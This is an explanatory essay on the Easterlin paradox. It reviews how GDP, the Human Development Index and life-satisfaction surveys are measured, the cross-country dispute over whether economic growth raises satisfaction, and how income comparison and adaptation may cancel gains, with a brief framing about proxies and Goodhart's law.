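# When Economic Indicators Rise and Life Satisfaction Does Not, and What This Predicts for AI Optimization

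## How output and life satisfaction are measured

Between 1959 and 2008, economic output per person in the United States almost tripled. Over the same period, pollsters repeatedly asked Americans to rate their lives on an imaginary ladder from 0, the worst life possible for them, to 10, the best. The average answer showed no clear trend within any run of comparable surveys. Economists have argued about gaps of this kind since Richard Easterlin described one in 1974. *The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026) reviews the dispute over the claim named after him, that richer people and countries are more satisfied at a given time, but long-run growth rates of income and satisfaction are not meaningfully related. The dispute also matters outside economics, because governments, companies and the AI systems they increasingly use base decisions on numbers that stand in for things nobody can measure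 directly.

*Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026) compiles the American ladder series from archived polls. The raw average rose from 6.58 in 1959 to 7.28 in 2008, but mostly at the points where the data switch from one survey to another. In ten polls from 1959 to 1989, the average stayed between 6.42 and 6.81. It was 6.96 in 2001, when a new survey series began, and fell to 6.67 by 2005. In 2006, when the figures start to come from the Gallup World Poll, it jumped to 7.18. However, a 1998 poll in the older series had already given 7.10, so some of the increase may have come before the change of source. Most of these polls reached between 1,000 and 1,600 people, so two years can differ by about 0.15 points through chance in sampling alone.

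### What GDP and the Human Development Index count

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Counting only final goods avoids counting flour twice, once when the mill sells it and again in the price of the bread. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for inflation. Real GDP per person, the figure that almost tripled, is real GDP divided by the population.

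Statisticians built GDP to measure production, and it leaves out much that people value. A grandmother who looks after a toddler for an afternoon adds nothing to GDP, while a childminder's fee for the same work does. When families switch from grandmothers to childminders, GDP therefore rises by more than the amount of care does. GDP does not count leisure time. Pollution does not reduce GDP, though paying a firm to clean up the pollution increases it. And because GDP per person is an average, it can grow strongly while a typical household gains little. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, publishes guidelines for statistical offices on surveying well-being. The introductory chapter, *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), lists personal relationships, free time and community life among the influences on well-being that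 discussions of progress may otherwise neglect.

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes a somewhat broader measure, the Human Development Index (HDI). The UNDP's *HDR25 Technical Notes* (2025) describe it as a summary of achievement in three dimensions: a long and healthy life, access to knowledge and a decent standard of living. The UNDP measures these by life expectancy, years of schooling and national income per person, and converts each into a score between 0 and 1. The health score runs from 0 at a life expectancy of 20 years to 1 at 85, so a life expectancy of 78 scores (78 − 20) / (85 − 20), or about 0.89. The income score uses a logarithm, so going from $1,000 to $2,000 raises it as much as going from $20,000 to $40,000.

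The HDI is the geometric mean of the three scores, which is the cube root of their product. Uneven scores therefore produce a lower result than an ordinary average would. A country scoring 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has an HDI of about 0.62, compared with an ordinary average of 0.70.

None of this involves asking people how their lives are going. The American contrast also remains when GDP is replaced with a broader index. Prati and Senik also plot an augmented HDI that includes a measure of liberal democracy, and it rose by 50% over the period. Some of that rise reflects GDP growth, since income is one of the index's four components, but it also reflects longer lives and more schooling.

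### The questions people answer

Life satisfaction is a person's own rating of their life as a whole. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) gives the standard wording: "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" Respondents answer from 0, "not at all satisfied", to 10, "completely satisfied". By 2023, close to 90% of OECD countries included a life satisfaction question in national household surveys.

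The Cantril ladder was devised by Hadley Cantril, an American social researcher, and Gallup still uses it. The interviewer describes a ladder with steps numbered from 0 to 10, where the top is "the best possible life for you" and the bottom is the worst, and asks respondents which step they feel they are standing on now. Respondents decide for themselves what the best and worst possible lives look like. The World Happiness Report ranks countries by their average ladder scores over three years. According to The Daily Beast's *World Happiness Report Reveals Dismal US Ranking*, Finland came first in the 2026 edition with 7.76 and the United States came 23rd with 6.82, a difference of less than one step.

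Both questions ask for a judgment. Questions about emotion rely more on memory, because respondents report how much of yesterday they felt happy, worried, calm or sad, from not at all to all of the time. Someone who rates their life at 8 can still have had a miserable day. Because a single day may be atypical, the OECD recommends asking these questions of at least 2,000 people, and preferably 5,000. Across countries, ladder scores correlate substantially with income, whereas daily feelings seem more closely tied to the time people spend with others, as Gallup notes. Whether a study finds that income has "made people happier" can therefore depend on which kind of question it used. The long-run dispute is about judgments of life, so it mostly involves life satisfaction and ladder scores.

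### Why researchers take the answers seriously

Life satisfaction ratings change when people's lives change, and they help predict what people do next. These are the main reasons to take the ratings seriously, although it is reasonable to be suspicious of a number that someone comes up with on the spot.

Unemployment is the best-studied case. *The long-lasting impact of unemployment on life satisfaction* (2020) uses a survey that began in the former East Germany and followed one age group for decades. People who had never been unemployed reported higher satisfaction in all 16 measurements, and people who had lost work repeatedly reported the lowest. That alone does not show that losing a job lowers satisfaction, since unhappy people may be more likely to lose or leave jobs. According to *Job displacement and subjective well-being* (2018), researchers addressed this problem by first comparing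 the same people before and after they became unemployed. They then limited the comparison to workers whose employer had shut down, where the worker's own mood could hardly have been the cause, and still found a drop in satisfaction.

Well-being scores also fall after bereavement and disability. *Resilience, Life Events, and Well-Being During Midlife* (2018) summarizes panel studies in which well-being fell after a spouse's death and took about seven years to recover, perhaps not completely, while recovery from severe disability was slow and often partial. *Lags And Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues, 2008) used twenty waves of a German panel and could not rule out full recovery from widowhood, though it found little sign that men get used to unemployment. The data sets differ on how fully people recover, but for judging the survey question, it matters more that scores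 fall when one would expect them to.

*The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) tests whether satisfaction scores predict what happens to people later, since nobody can check a feeling directly. It uses long-running panels from Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia, in which people scored their satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health. The panels also show whether they had moved house, separated, changed jobs or gone into hospital a year later. These events were more common among people with lower scores, and the relationship was close to linear. In 9 of 12 comparisons, the single score predicted the outcome better than a set of facts about people's lives, including income, employment, education and family. The margin was often small. For moving house in Germany, the score explained 9.1% of the variation and the set of facts explained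 8.9%.

This is good evidence that the answers carry information, but weaker evidence on whether a national average meant the same thing in 2008 as in 1959. Kaiser and Oswald's scores concern parts of life rather than life as a whole, and their equations remove year-to-year changes shared by everyone. If everyone slowly became stricter in their scoring, a person who fell below their own usual score would still be more likely to leave, and the study's results would be much the same.

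### Where the answers are weak

Unlike GDP, the life satisfaction scale has an upper limit, which is 10. If the American average had tripled along with output, it would have reached nearly 20. Someone who once answered 10 cannot give a higher score, even if their life has improved since. This limit cannot fully explain the flat American trend, though, because an average around 6.5 leaves plenty of room to rise.

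A step on the ladder is also not a physical unit like the kilogram, so its meaning may have changed between 1959 and 2008. If the "best possible life" people can imagine improves as the world does, the same answer comes to represent a better life. Researchers call this change in what people mean by a given number "rescaling".

The lack of a unit also makes averages hard to compare, as the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued in 2019. If the numbers only put answers in order, the distances between them are assumed, and a different assumption can reverse which group has the higher average. Suppose everyone in one town answers 6, while in another half the people answer 3 and half answer 8. The first town has the higher average, 6 against 5.5. But if the people at 8 are so much better off that 12 would describe them better, the second town's average rises to 7.5. The usual defence is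 that people seem to treat the steps as roughly equal in size, and the near-straight lines in Kaiser and Oswald's data fit with that. After reviewing the critique and the replies, the OECD (2025) describes a research consensus that the data are meaningful for outcomes that matter to policy. That seems right for large differences between groups, but small differences deserve more caution when the groups' answers are spread very differently.

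The questions asked before the ladder can also affect the answers. Throughout 2008, Gallup's daily American survey asked a few bland political questions, such as which party the respondent identified with, immediately before the ladder. The average was 6.5. In early 2009, Gallup asked the political questions of only a random half of its sample, and the other half placed their lives higher. Working with the economist Angus Deaton, Gallup's analysts re-estimated the 2008 average at 6.8. The political questions had therefore lowered the average by 0.3 points, which is more than two-fifths of the raw rise between 1959 and 2008. The corrected average is still about half a point below the 7.28 that Gallup's World Poll recorded for the same country in the same year, using the same ladder.

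Other survey changes also make answers hard to compare over time. The OECD reports that people give higher answers by telephone than face to face, and somewhat lower ones online. In some waves of the World Values Survey, one of the main sources for long-run comparisons, a question about the respondent's finances came just before the one about life satisfaction. O'Connor argues that researchers have to adjust for this or drop the affected surveys. A statistical office that wants to change its questionnaire can measure the resulting break by running the old and new versions side by side on split samples. Prati and Senik report no such overlap at the joins in the American series, which is why that series is read one run at a time.

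The ladder question often makes people think of wealth and power. August Nilsson of Lund University and colleagues (2024) found this in an experiment with about 1,500 British adults, in which replacing "best possible life" with wording about the most harmonious life changed what people thought of. A ladder score may therefore measure something narrower than "happiness", the word headlines use for it. A question that makes people think about money should also respond more to rising incomes than other questions do, and O’Connor points out that this could strengthen the measured link between GDP and satisfaction. That makes it harder to dismiss ladder scores that stayed flat while output tripled.

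### Proxies, targets and three readings of the gap

Suppose a woman wants to get fitter and buys a step counter. Her step count is a proxy, a measurable quantity she uses in place of something she values but finds harder to measure. If her insurer then offers a discount for 10,000 steps a day, the count becomes a target, meaning a measure on which rewards, penalties or automated decisions depend. Optimization is the search for whatever raises the score. She could walk to work, which would also make her fitter, but the discount gives her a reason to swing her arm on the sofa, which raises only the count. Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to stop reflecting what it stands for once someone uses it as a target.

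GDP per person is a proxy in this sense when people use it to judge how well a country is doing. The average survey answer is a proxy too, for latent satisfaction, which is how satisfied people actually are, as opposed to the number they report. Because both measures are proxies, rising GDP per person alongside flat average survey answers can be interpreted in more than one way.

Americans may really have been no more satisfied in 2008 than in 1959, even though they produced and consumed far more. Their expectations may have risen as fast as their incomes, or growth may have brought losses that cancelled the gains.

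Alternatively, Americans may have become more satisfied, but their survey answers did not rise because they graded their lives more strictly as their idea of a good life improved. Prati and Senik stress that this is hard to distinguish from satisfaction that really stagnated because expectations rose. Both would produce the same series of answers, and in their judgment no study has definitively separated the two.

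The economic indicator may also have been distorted, so that it rose by more than the living conditions it stands for. This happens unintentionally when paid childcare replaces unpaid childcare, and deliberately when an official inflates the figures to meet a growth target. Distortion is unlikely to explain all of the American case, since life expectancy rose by about eight years over the same period, but it quite plausibly explains part of it and is compatible with either of the other explanations.

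The practical consequences are very different in each case. If satisfaction stagnated, faster growth of the same kind is a poor way to raise it. If the surveys missed a real improvement, a government that judged its policies by survey scores might abandon ones that were working. If the indicator was distorted, pushing it higher could widen the gap.

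## Whether faster growth raises life satisfaction in the long run

Figures from the United States alone cannot show whether growth makes people more satisfied, because something else may have lowered American satisfaction while growth raised it. Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven mention the decline of family life as one possibility in *Economic Growth and Happiness in Nations Between 1946-2019*, a draft from about 2023. Researchers on both sides of the dispute therefore compare many countries to see whether satisfaction rose more in those that grew faster.

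### How the claim changed

When Easterlin published his article in 1974, the only long series on happiness came from the United States and covered 1946 to 1970. Average happiness rose for some years and then fell back. He added more countries in 1995, including Japan from 1958 to 1987. By 2010 he and his co-authors had added poorer and formerly communist countries. They had also specified that the claim was about long-run trends, since satisfaction falls in recessions. The most extensive version is a 2022 handbook chapter by Easterlin and O'Connor, which uses data on up to 123 countries.

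The claim also became narrower. Ruut Veenhoven, a Dutch sociologist who has argued with Easterlin in print since 1991, sees this as a retreat. Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven say Easterlin first held that rich and poor nations did not differ in average happiness, and gave that up when better data arrived. They say he then held that growth did not raise happiness, and had to make an exception for recessions and recoveries. O'Connor, Easterlin's co-author and so a party to the dispute, describes the same history as a definition that became more exact as data accumulated. Both accounts have some merit. But the remaining claim is the one a government would most want to know about, because it concerns lasting gains.

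### How the test works

The test starts with each country separately. Suppose a country's surveys gave average satisfaction of 6.0 in 1990, 6.3 in 2000, 6.1 in 2010 and 6.4 in 2020. The country's satisfaction trend is the slope of the straight line that best fits those four points, which is 0.01 points a year. If its real GDP per person rose from $20,000 to $36,200 over the same 30 years, it grew by 2% a year. The country then becomes one dot on a chart, at 2 on the horizontal axis for growth and 0.01 on the vertical axis for the satisfaction trend.

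The researchers do this for every country and fit a line through the dots:

satisfaction trend = a + b × growth rate

The dispute is about the slope, b, which is the extra satisfaction, in points per year, that goes with each extra percentage point of annual growth. If b is clearly above zero, faster-growing countries gained satisfaction faster. The constant, a, is the expected trend in satisfaction for a country with no growth.

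The main difficulty is that satisfaction follows the business cycle. Americans' ratings fell to a record low in the recession of 2007 to 2009 and improved as the economy recovered. A country where satisfaction always returned to 6.5 in good times and dropped to 6.2 in bad ones would have no long-run trend. But if its surveys started at the bottom of a recession and ended at the next peak six years later, they would show satisfaction rising by 0.05 points a year alongside rapid growth. A second such country, surveyed from peak to trough, would show slow growth and falling satisfaction. On a graph of the change in satisfaction against economic growth, a line through the two countries would slope steeply upwards, even though neither has a long-run trend in satisfaction.

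For this reason Easterlin and O'Connor leave out any country with fewer than 12 years of data. When they lowered the minimum to 10 years in the Gallup data, they found a statistically significant positive slope. They also cite Stefano Bartolini and Francesco Sarracino (2014), who found that the link between growth and satisfaction weakened as the period lengthened and was no longer significant over 15 years or more, as one would expect if recoveries were producing the link. Still, the 12-year cutoff is a judgment, and a result that changes between 10 and 12 years is not very sturdy.

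Some critics instead check whether a country's satisfaction was above its own average in years when its GDP was also higher. This method does not isolate trends, and O'Connor objects that it mostly picks up year-to-year movements. He makes this point about *The Easterlin paradox at 50*, a 2024 paper by Ekaterina Oparina, Andrew Clark and Richard Layard, which found a stronger link in low-income countries. He considers this a short-run result that does not contradict a claim about trends.

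### What the slopes come to

Easterlin and O'Connor run the test on two sets of surveys. The World Values Survey and its European counterpart have asked about life satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 10 since 1981, in a slowly growing list of countries. Gallup's World Poll uses the Cantril ladder and covers far more countries, but only from 2005. The table compares their slopes with those of Veenhoven and his co-authors, who draw on a larger archive of happiness surveys.

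| Analysis | Countries | Average length of series | Slope b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easterlin and O’Connor, values surveys | 54 | 28 years | 0.001 |
| The same, with 13 formerly communist countries added | 67 | 27 years | 0.005 |
| Easterlin and O’Connor, Gallup, without formerly communist countries | 96 | 14 years | 0.002 |
| Veenhoven and Vergunst (2014) | 67 | 10 to over 40 years | 0.0034 |
| Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven | 48 | 36 years | 0.0035 |

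All the slopes are positive but small, and the two sides disagree less about the numbers than about how to interpret them. In the 54-country sample, differences in growth account for about 0.1% of the variation in satisfaction trends. Without the added countries, neither of Easterlin and O'Connor's slopes is statistically distinguishable from zero.

Satisfaction still rose in those 54 countries, by about 0.017 points a year on average, or nearly half a point over 28 years. The countries that grew fastest did not see larger gains. The claim that satisfaction never rises, which people often mistake for the Easterlin paradox, is false.

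Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven make the same mistake in the other direction. In their draft, they count 67 series in which satisfaction rose as the economy grew and 25 in which it fell, and treat the difference as evidence against Easterlin. But the economy grew in every country they studied, so the count shows only that satisfaction usually rose. Their slope is better evidence. It rests on series of at least 20 years with at least 10 surveys each, stricter conditions than Easterlin and O'Connor's. But several countries appear more than once, because the archive holds answers to differently worded questions. When they use only identical questions, the correlation between growth and rising satisfaction drops from 0.28 to 0.17.

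In the same analysis, satisfaction measured on the ladder followed growth less closely than overall happiness did, and the relationship was negative when only identical questions were compared. This fits poorly with the view that the ladder responds more to money than other questions do. Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven suggest that the ladder leads people to compare themselves with others, whose incomes are rising too.

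The best-known critics are the economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers, who reassessed the paradox in 2008. Michael Plant, who leads the Happier Lives Institute, a well-being research organisation, reviews the debate in *Will faster economic growth make us happier?* (2022). He reports their conclusion that the paradox is an illusion and growth is making people happier, but thinks Easterlin has the better argument. O'Connor objects that Stevenson and Wolfers's later work with Daniel Sacks shortened the series and left out data that were available at the time.

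### The 13 "expansion-only" countries

Adding 13 countries to the values surveys multiplies the slope by five and makes it statistically significant. The 13 include Slovenia, Romania, Ukraine and Georgia, and most are in Eastern Europe. All went through an economic collapse when communism ended, and their satisfaction surveys began near the end of that collapse or after it. Easterlin and O’Connor call them "expansion-only" countries because the surveys covered only the recovery. In ten other countries in transition from communism, including Russia, Hungary and Poland, the surveys began early enough to cover most or all of the collapse.

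The group averages show why the 13 have such an effect. The last column gives the slope among only the countries in that group.

| Group (values surveys, 1981–2019) | Countries | GDP growth per year | Satisfaction trend per year | Slope within group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion-only | 13 | 5.1% | 0.092 | −0.009 |
| Other transition countries | 10 | 2.9% | 0.036 | −0.005 |
| Less developed | 21 | 4.2% | 0.024 | −0.003 |
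| Developed | 23 | 2.3% | 0.002 | 0.001 |

The 13 countries had the fastest growth and the largest gains in life satisfaction, so they sit in the upper right of the chart and tilt the line upwards. They gained about two points each over an average of 22 years, which is a very large change for a national average.

Easterlin and O'Connor argue that this is the trough-to-peak problem on a large scale. When communism ended, people lost guaranteed jobs, health care and childcare, and their families came under strain. Surveys that start after such a loss will show satisfaction recovering, but they cannot show whether it ended up higher than before. Easterlin and O'Connor add that the faster-growing countries in the group did not gain more satisfaction, although one would expect them to if growth had driven the recovery.

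Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven call the exclusion "questionable, to say the least". They regard the 13 excluded countries, which grew quickly and became much more satisfied, as a natural experiment, and argue that leaving them out removes the best evidence for an effect. They also report that their own positive correlation does not depend on Eastern Europe. Only three countries from the region had data series long enough to include, and the correlation was still 0.18 without them.

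Setting the 13 countries apart seems better justified, because a trend measured from the bottom of a collapse is a poor guide to what an extra point of growth would do in an ordinary country. However, the argument from within the group is weaker than it looks. Thirteen data points are too few to estimate a slope precisely, and in Easterlin and O'Connor's own regression the slope is not distinguishable from the one for developed countries. The region's rise in life satisfaction is also getting harder to describe as a return to normal, since Slovenia and Czechia are level with the United States or slightly ahead of it in the latest ladder scores. Nobody knows how people there would have answered in 1985, so recovery is still hard to separate from real improvement. In either case, these countries also gained political freedoms that growth alone does not bring.

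### How large the effect would be

O'Connor argues that the effect would be too small to matter even if it were real. At the largest slope in any of the 2022 analyses, 0.01, a country that raised its growth rate by one percentage point would need about 100 years to gain one point of satisfaction. At slopes of 0.002 and 0.001, it would need 500 and 1,000 years.

Much of the 100-year wait comes from how slowly one extra percentage point of growth builds up, so the wait alone doesn't prove that growth hardly matters. If two countries start with the same income and one grows at 2% a year while the other grows at 3%, after 100 years the first has multiplied its income by 7.24 and the second by 19.22. The second is then about 2.65 times as rich, so the 100-year figure means that one extra point of satisfaction corresponds to 2.65 times the income.

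That can be compared with the differences between countries today. Researchers usually measure these per log unit of income, because equal percentage differences in income tend to go with equal differences in satisfaction. One log unit means 2.72 times the income, and a doubling is 0.69 log units. Across countries, a doubling of income goes with slightly under half a point on the ladder, or about 0.7 points per log unit. A country 2.65 times as rich as another (0.98 log units) would therefore score about 0.7 points higher. The slope behind the 100-year figure implies a gain of one point for the same difference in income. That effect is not negligible. It is larger than the gap between rich and poor countries would suggest, and if it held everywhere there would be no paradox to explain.

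The slope of 0.01 probably does not hold everywhere. It comes from the formerly communist countries in the Gallup data, so it is an upper bound rather than a best estimate. Easterlin and O'Connor's main slopes imply that multiplying income by 2.65 adds 0.1 or 0.2 points to life satisfaction, well below the 0.7 points that the comparison between countries suggests. This shortfall is the paradox, and describing it is a more useful way to state the claim than giving a number of years.

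Whether the shortfall is surprising depends on why rich countries are more satisfied. As O'Connor describes Easterlin's "head-start" hypothesis, the north-western European countries that industrialised first also had strong institutions and good schooling, and were the first to adopt job protection and social safety nets. On this view, they are rich and satisfied for overlapping historical reasons, so a poor country that only raised its income would not catch up with them in satisfaction.

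A regression in the World Happiness Report fits this idea fairly well. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) estimates how ladder scores vary with income while holding five other things equal: social support, healthy life expectancy, freedom, generosity and corruption. The income coefficient falls to about 0.3 points per log unit, so 2.65 times the income would go with a score 0.29 points higher. The Gallup trends imply a slightly smaller rise of 0.2 points. But growth helps pay for hospitals and helps people live longer, so holding health equal leaves out part of the effect growth may have. The full effect could lie between the two figures or outside them.

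The trend data are too imprecise to narrow down the long-run effect of growth much. The Gallup slope of 0.002 has a standard error of 0.003, which gives a 95% range from roughly −0.004 to 0.008. That range includes both zero and 0.007, the slope that would match the full gap between rich and poor countries. The values surveys give a somewhat narrower range, about −0.003 to 0.005, but they ask about life satisfaction, which varies less with income between countries than the ladder does. So although the data show no significant relationship, they do not rule out that growth matters quite a lot in the long run.

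Veenhoven rejects significance tests here, arguing that the countries are not a random sample from a larger population. That would be reasonable if the aim were only to describe these countries in these decades, but predicting the effects of future growth requires allowing for chance.

### The Founders Pledge reanalysis

The most detailed public argument about the size of the effect took place on an online forum in 2022. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on where to donate, wanted to know whether promoting growth could compete with its other options. In *Does Economic Growth Meaningfully Improve Well-being?*, it accepted Easterlin and O'Connor's slopes for the sake of argument and calculated that doubling a country's income, which takes 71 years of one extra percentage point of growth, would add 0.07 or 0.17 points, depending on the slope. It compared these gains with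 those from cash transfers to poor households. The Happier Lives Institute's review of such transfers implies that doubling a household's income adds about 0.14 points for each member. Donors generally regard cash transfers as money well spent, so Founders Pledge saw no reason to dismiss growth.

Small gains also add up when a whole population receives them. The charity considered a hypothetical increase in Ethiopia's growth rate from 2% to 3% for 40 years, with a population of 115 million. After discounting later benefits, it estimated that this would be equivalent to doubling the income of about 400 million people for a year, and that donors should be willing to pay $10 billion for it. It did not claim that anyone knows how to raise growth that much for $10 billion.

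The reanalysis then tested how much the Gallup slope depended on the choice of countries and years. Easterlin and O'Connor treat China as a transition economy and leave it out. Founders Pledge also left out India, arguing that it too moved gradually away from socialism, and the gain per doubling rose from 0.17 to 0.3 points. Extending the data from 2019 to 2020 also gave 0.3. Both results are closer to the half a point found between countries than to zero. The 2020 result deserves less weight, because this method calculates growth from the first and last years of a series, and 2020 was the first year of the pandemic. The India result is more informative because it shows how much the slope can depend on a single country when that country grows much faster than most.

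Plant and O'Connor both replied under the post. Plant, who had sided with Easterlin a few months earlier, now concluded that there was probably too little data to know whether the paradox was true. He credited Caspar Kaiser, co-author of the study of satisfaction scores and later life events, with pointing out how large the standard errors were. Plant argued that with estimates this imprecise, a shift from 0.17 to 0.3 after a small change in method is mostly luck. He also doubted the comparison with cash transfers, because they make some people richer than others, while growth makes everyone richer together. If doubling income adds only 0.1 points, gaining a full point would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the income.

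O'Connor objected to thinking in doublings at all. The doubling takes 71 years, longer than a lifetime in some countries, and the extra income arrives gradually. He calculated that the extra income over those 71 years adds up to about 32 years of doubled income, which makes a gain of 0.14 points look tiny. Founders Pledge answered that the yearly gains in satisfaction must be added up too. After 13.5 years of faster growth, people have received extra income worth one year of doubled income and extra satisfaction worth 0.2 points for one year. O'Connor accepted that sum once the unit was clear, but still denied that a slope estimated from slow, sustained growth could be applied to a sudden jump in income.

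O'Connor gave the slope between countries as 0.342 per log unit and concluded that this relationship was small too. But his equation gives a satisfaction score of about 0.2 for an income of $10,000, which cannot be an average on the ladder, so the units are almost certainly standard deviations. One standard deviation is about two ladder points, which would make the slope about 0.7 points per log unit, the same as the charity's figure.

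Founders Pledge also argued that alternatives to growth might do no better. It ran the same test with changes in health, pollution and welfare provision in place of growth, and the slopes were much smaller or had the wrong sign. Satisfaction even appeared to rise in countries where pollution worsened. The charity itself placed little confidence in these results, which are better evidence that the test is blunt than that pollution raises satisfaction. O'Connor pointed to his own study with Easterlin of ten European countries, in which the generosity of the social safety net was the best predictor of long-run changes in satisfaction. The charity's welfare data covered only about 30 countries, and O'Connor noted that they appeared to measure spending, which rises automatically when more people lose their jobs.

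### Where countries stand now

The World Happiness Report 2026 compares ladder scores from 2023–2025 with those from 2006–2010. Among the 136 countries with data for both periods, Helliwell and colleagues find significant gains in 79, significant losses in 41, and no clear change in 16. According to Gallup, the smallest significant changes were a rise of 0.15 points and a fall of 0.11. Twenty-one countries gained a point or more, most of them in Central and Eastern Europe, and eight lost more than a point, most of them in or near war zones.

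Western industrial countries did worse, with 15 significant losses and 4 significant gains. Most of them were growing slowly, which might explain why they gained less than Eastern Europe, but not why satisfaction fell. If growth raises satisfaction, even slow growth should add a little, so something else must have outweighed it. These totals alone do not test the paradox, because they do not compare each country's change in satisfaction with its growth rate.

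Trends so far do not show growth raising life satisfaction more in poor countries than in rich ones, although many people would expect it to because an extra thousand dollars buys more that matters there. Comparisons at a single point in time support that expectation. In the Gallup data, the slope is 0.002 for 71 less developed countries and 0.007 for developed ones, and neither is significant. O'Connor gives Nigeria and India as examples. Nigeria was the poorest of the 67 countries in the values surveys, and its GDP per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012 while average life satisfaction fell. In India, satisfaction stagnated despite similarly impressive growth. On the ladder in 2023–2025, Nigeria averaged 4.79 and India 4.54, placing them 106th and 116th of 147 countries.

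Both cases have weaknesses. Nigeria's early GDP figures may well be too low, because a fivefold rise in 22 years means growth of more than 7% a year per person, which very few countries have ever sustained. Removing India nearly doubled the Gallup slope. Both cases are still good evidence that rapid growth can fail to raise satisfaction, though they cannot show how often it fails. In Brazil, GDP per person more than doubled and satisfaction rose modestly. Satisfaction rose more in South Africa and Russia as they grew richer, but apartheid also ended in South Africa, and communism in Russia.

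Life satisfaction in the United States was flat and is now falling. The country's average ladder score was 7.18 in 2006, 7.28 in 2008 and 6.82 in 2023–2025, although output per person is now much higher than in 2006 or 2008. All three scores come from the same survey, so a change of source cannot explain the fall. Gallup attributes the country's slide from 17th to 23rd place largely to lower ratings among young adults.

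## How comparison and adaptation cancel income gains

Suppose an office worker gets a 10% pay rise. If everyone else in the office gets the same, she is no further ahead of them than before, and the rise may please her less than if only she had received it. Even if only she gets it, she may be used to the money within a few years. Comparison with other people and adaptation to one's own circumstances are the original explanations of the Easterlin paradox, and either could explain how a country grows richer while its people feel no better about their lives.

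Comparison and adaptation both raise the standard by which people judge their income. Comparison depends on what others earn and can take effect at once, whereas adaptation takes time and would happen even if nobody else's income changed. In practice they can be hard to tell apart. O'Connor notes that people's comparison group changes when they study, move house or change jobs. A nurse who retrains as a doctor may start to compare her salary with other doctors' salaries, and if her satisfaction fades as a result, the decline would look like adaptation in survey data.

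### A model of comparison

Easterlin relied on comparison in his 1974 article, borrowing a model that the economist James Duesenberry had published in 1949. A simple version is:

satisfaction = a × ln(own income) − b × ln(comparison income)

A person's comparison income is the income of the people they compare themselves with. Because income enters the equation as a natural logarithm, ln, equal percentage changes in income have equal effects. The weight on a person's own income is a, and the weight on comparison income is b.

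If a = 1 and b = 0.8, a person whose income doubles while everyone else's stays the same gains ln 2, or 0.69, in satisfaction. If everyone's income doubles, comparison income doubles too, which subtracts 0.8 × 0.69 = 0.55 and leaves each person with a gain of only 0.14. Everyone still has a good reason to want more money, because anyone who doubled their income while others' stayed the same would gain five times as much.

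Much of an individual's gain also comes at other people's expense. Suppose ten colleagues earn the same and one of them gets a 10% rise, which adds 0.095 to her satisfaction. For each of the other nine, colleagues' average pay rises by about 1.1% and satisfaction falls by a little under 0.009. Together they lose 0.080, most of what she gained.

When b equals a, raising everyone's income by the same proportion leaves average satisfaction unchanged, although richer people are still more satisfied than their poorer neighbours. This reproduces most of the paradox, but it doesn't explain why rich countries are more satisfied than poor ones, because people in a country twice as rich would also compare themselves with compatriots who are twice as rich. If people instead compared themselves with the whole world, countries that outgrew the others should have pulled ahead in satisfaction, and the cross-country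 test found no clear sign of that. O'Connor writes that comparison alone could in theory account for both halves of the paradox, but he too uses a historical explanation, the head-start hypothesis, for the gap between countries.

### Neighbours' earnings

Erzo Luttmer (2005), in *Neighbors as Negatives*, matched the happiness answers of about 10,000 Americans to average earnings in the areas where they lived. Among people with the same income, those with higher-earning neighbours were less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings was associated with about the same loss of happiness as an equal fall in a person's own income, which would put b close to a. The relationship was stronger among people who socialised more with their neighbours. The survey had interviewed the same people twice, so Luttmer could also check whether the result arose because unhappy people had moved to richer areas. He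 concluded that it did not.

*Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) distinguishes four ways that other people's income can affect well-being. That income can pay for public goods such as parks and schools, raise the cost of living, change what people expect to earn themselves, or affect them directly through comparison or altruism. In the paper's American Gallup data, well-being is higher where people in the same ZIP code, a small postal district, have higher incomes, and lower where the surrounding metropolitan area is richer.

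This makes Luttmer's estimate harder to apply to national growth. If rich neighbours lower satisfaction by making housing more expensive, b in the model is too high, because part of it is a price effect, not a comparison effect. Real GDP is already adjusted for rising prices, so subtracting that part of the loss from the benefits of growth would count it twice.

### Experiments with pay information

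A better test would change only what people know about others' pay. In *Inequality at Work*, Card, Mas and colleagues (2011) ran such a test after the *Sacramento Bee* newspaper put the salaries of California's public employees online in 2008. They emailed a random selection of staff at three University of California campuses about the website. A few days later they surveyed all staff, including those who had not received the email.

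The email raised the share of people who had used the site from about 20% to nearly 50%. At the Los Angeles campus, where the survey also asked what people had looked up, 87% of the new users had checked the pay of colleagues in their own department.

Among employees paid less than the median for their department and type of job, the email lowered an index of satisfaction with pay and work by a tenth of a standard deviation. It also raised the share who said they were very likely to look for a new job by 4.3 percentage points, about a fifth more than in the control group. People in the bottom quarter of their department accounted for most of these effects. Those paid above the median were no more satisfied than before.

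A drop of a tenth of a standard deviation is small, but most people who received the email did not visit the site because of it. If the email affected only the people who did, their satisfaction fell by about a third of a standard deviation. That probably overstates the effect on a typical employee, since people who care most about their colleagues' pay are the most likely to look it up.

Only about a fifth of staff answered the survey. To test whether the email's mention of "pay inequality" had put low-paid staff in a bad mood, Card and colleagues sent some Los Angeles staff a similar email about a website that listed only top administrators' pay. That email had no significant effect on low-paid employees, so the wording probably doesn't explain the original result.

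In the same experiment, when the equations included both the size of the pay gap and a person's rank in the department, rank predicted the loss of satisfaction and the gap no longer did. Economic growth cannot raise people's average rank. If everyone's pay doubles, everyone keeps the same rank, and to the extent that people care about rank, they gain nothing. However, job satisfaction is only one part of life satisfaction, and the experiment tested the effect of learning about pay differences, an effect that may fade.

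In 2001, Norway's tax records became easy to search online, so anyone could look up anyone else's income. Perez-Truglia (2020), in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, used surveys from 1985 to 2013 and found that this change widened the life satisfaction gap between richer and poorer people by 21% and the happiness gap by 29%.

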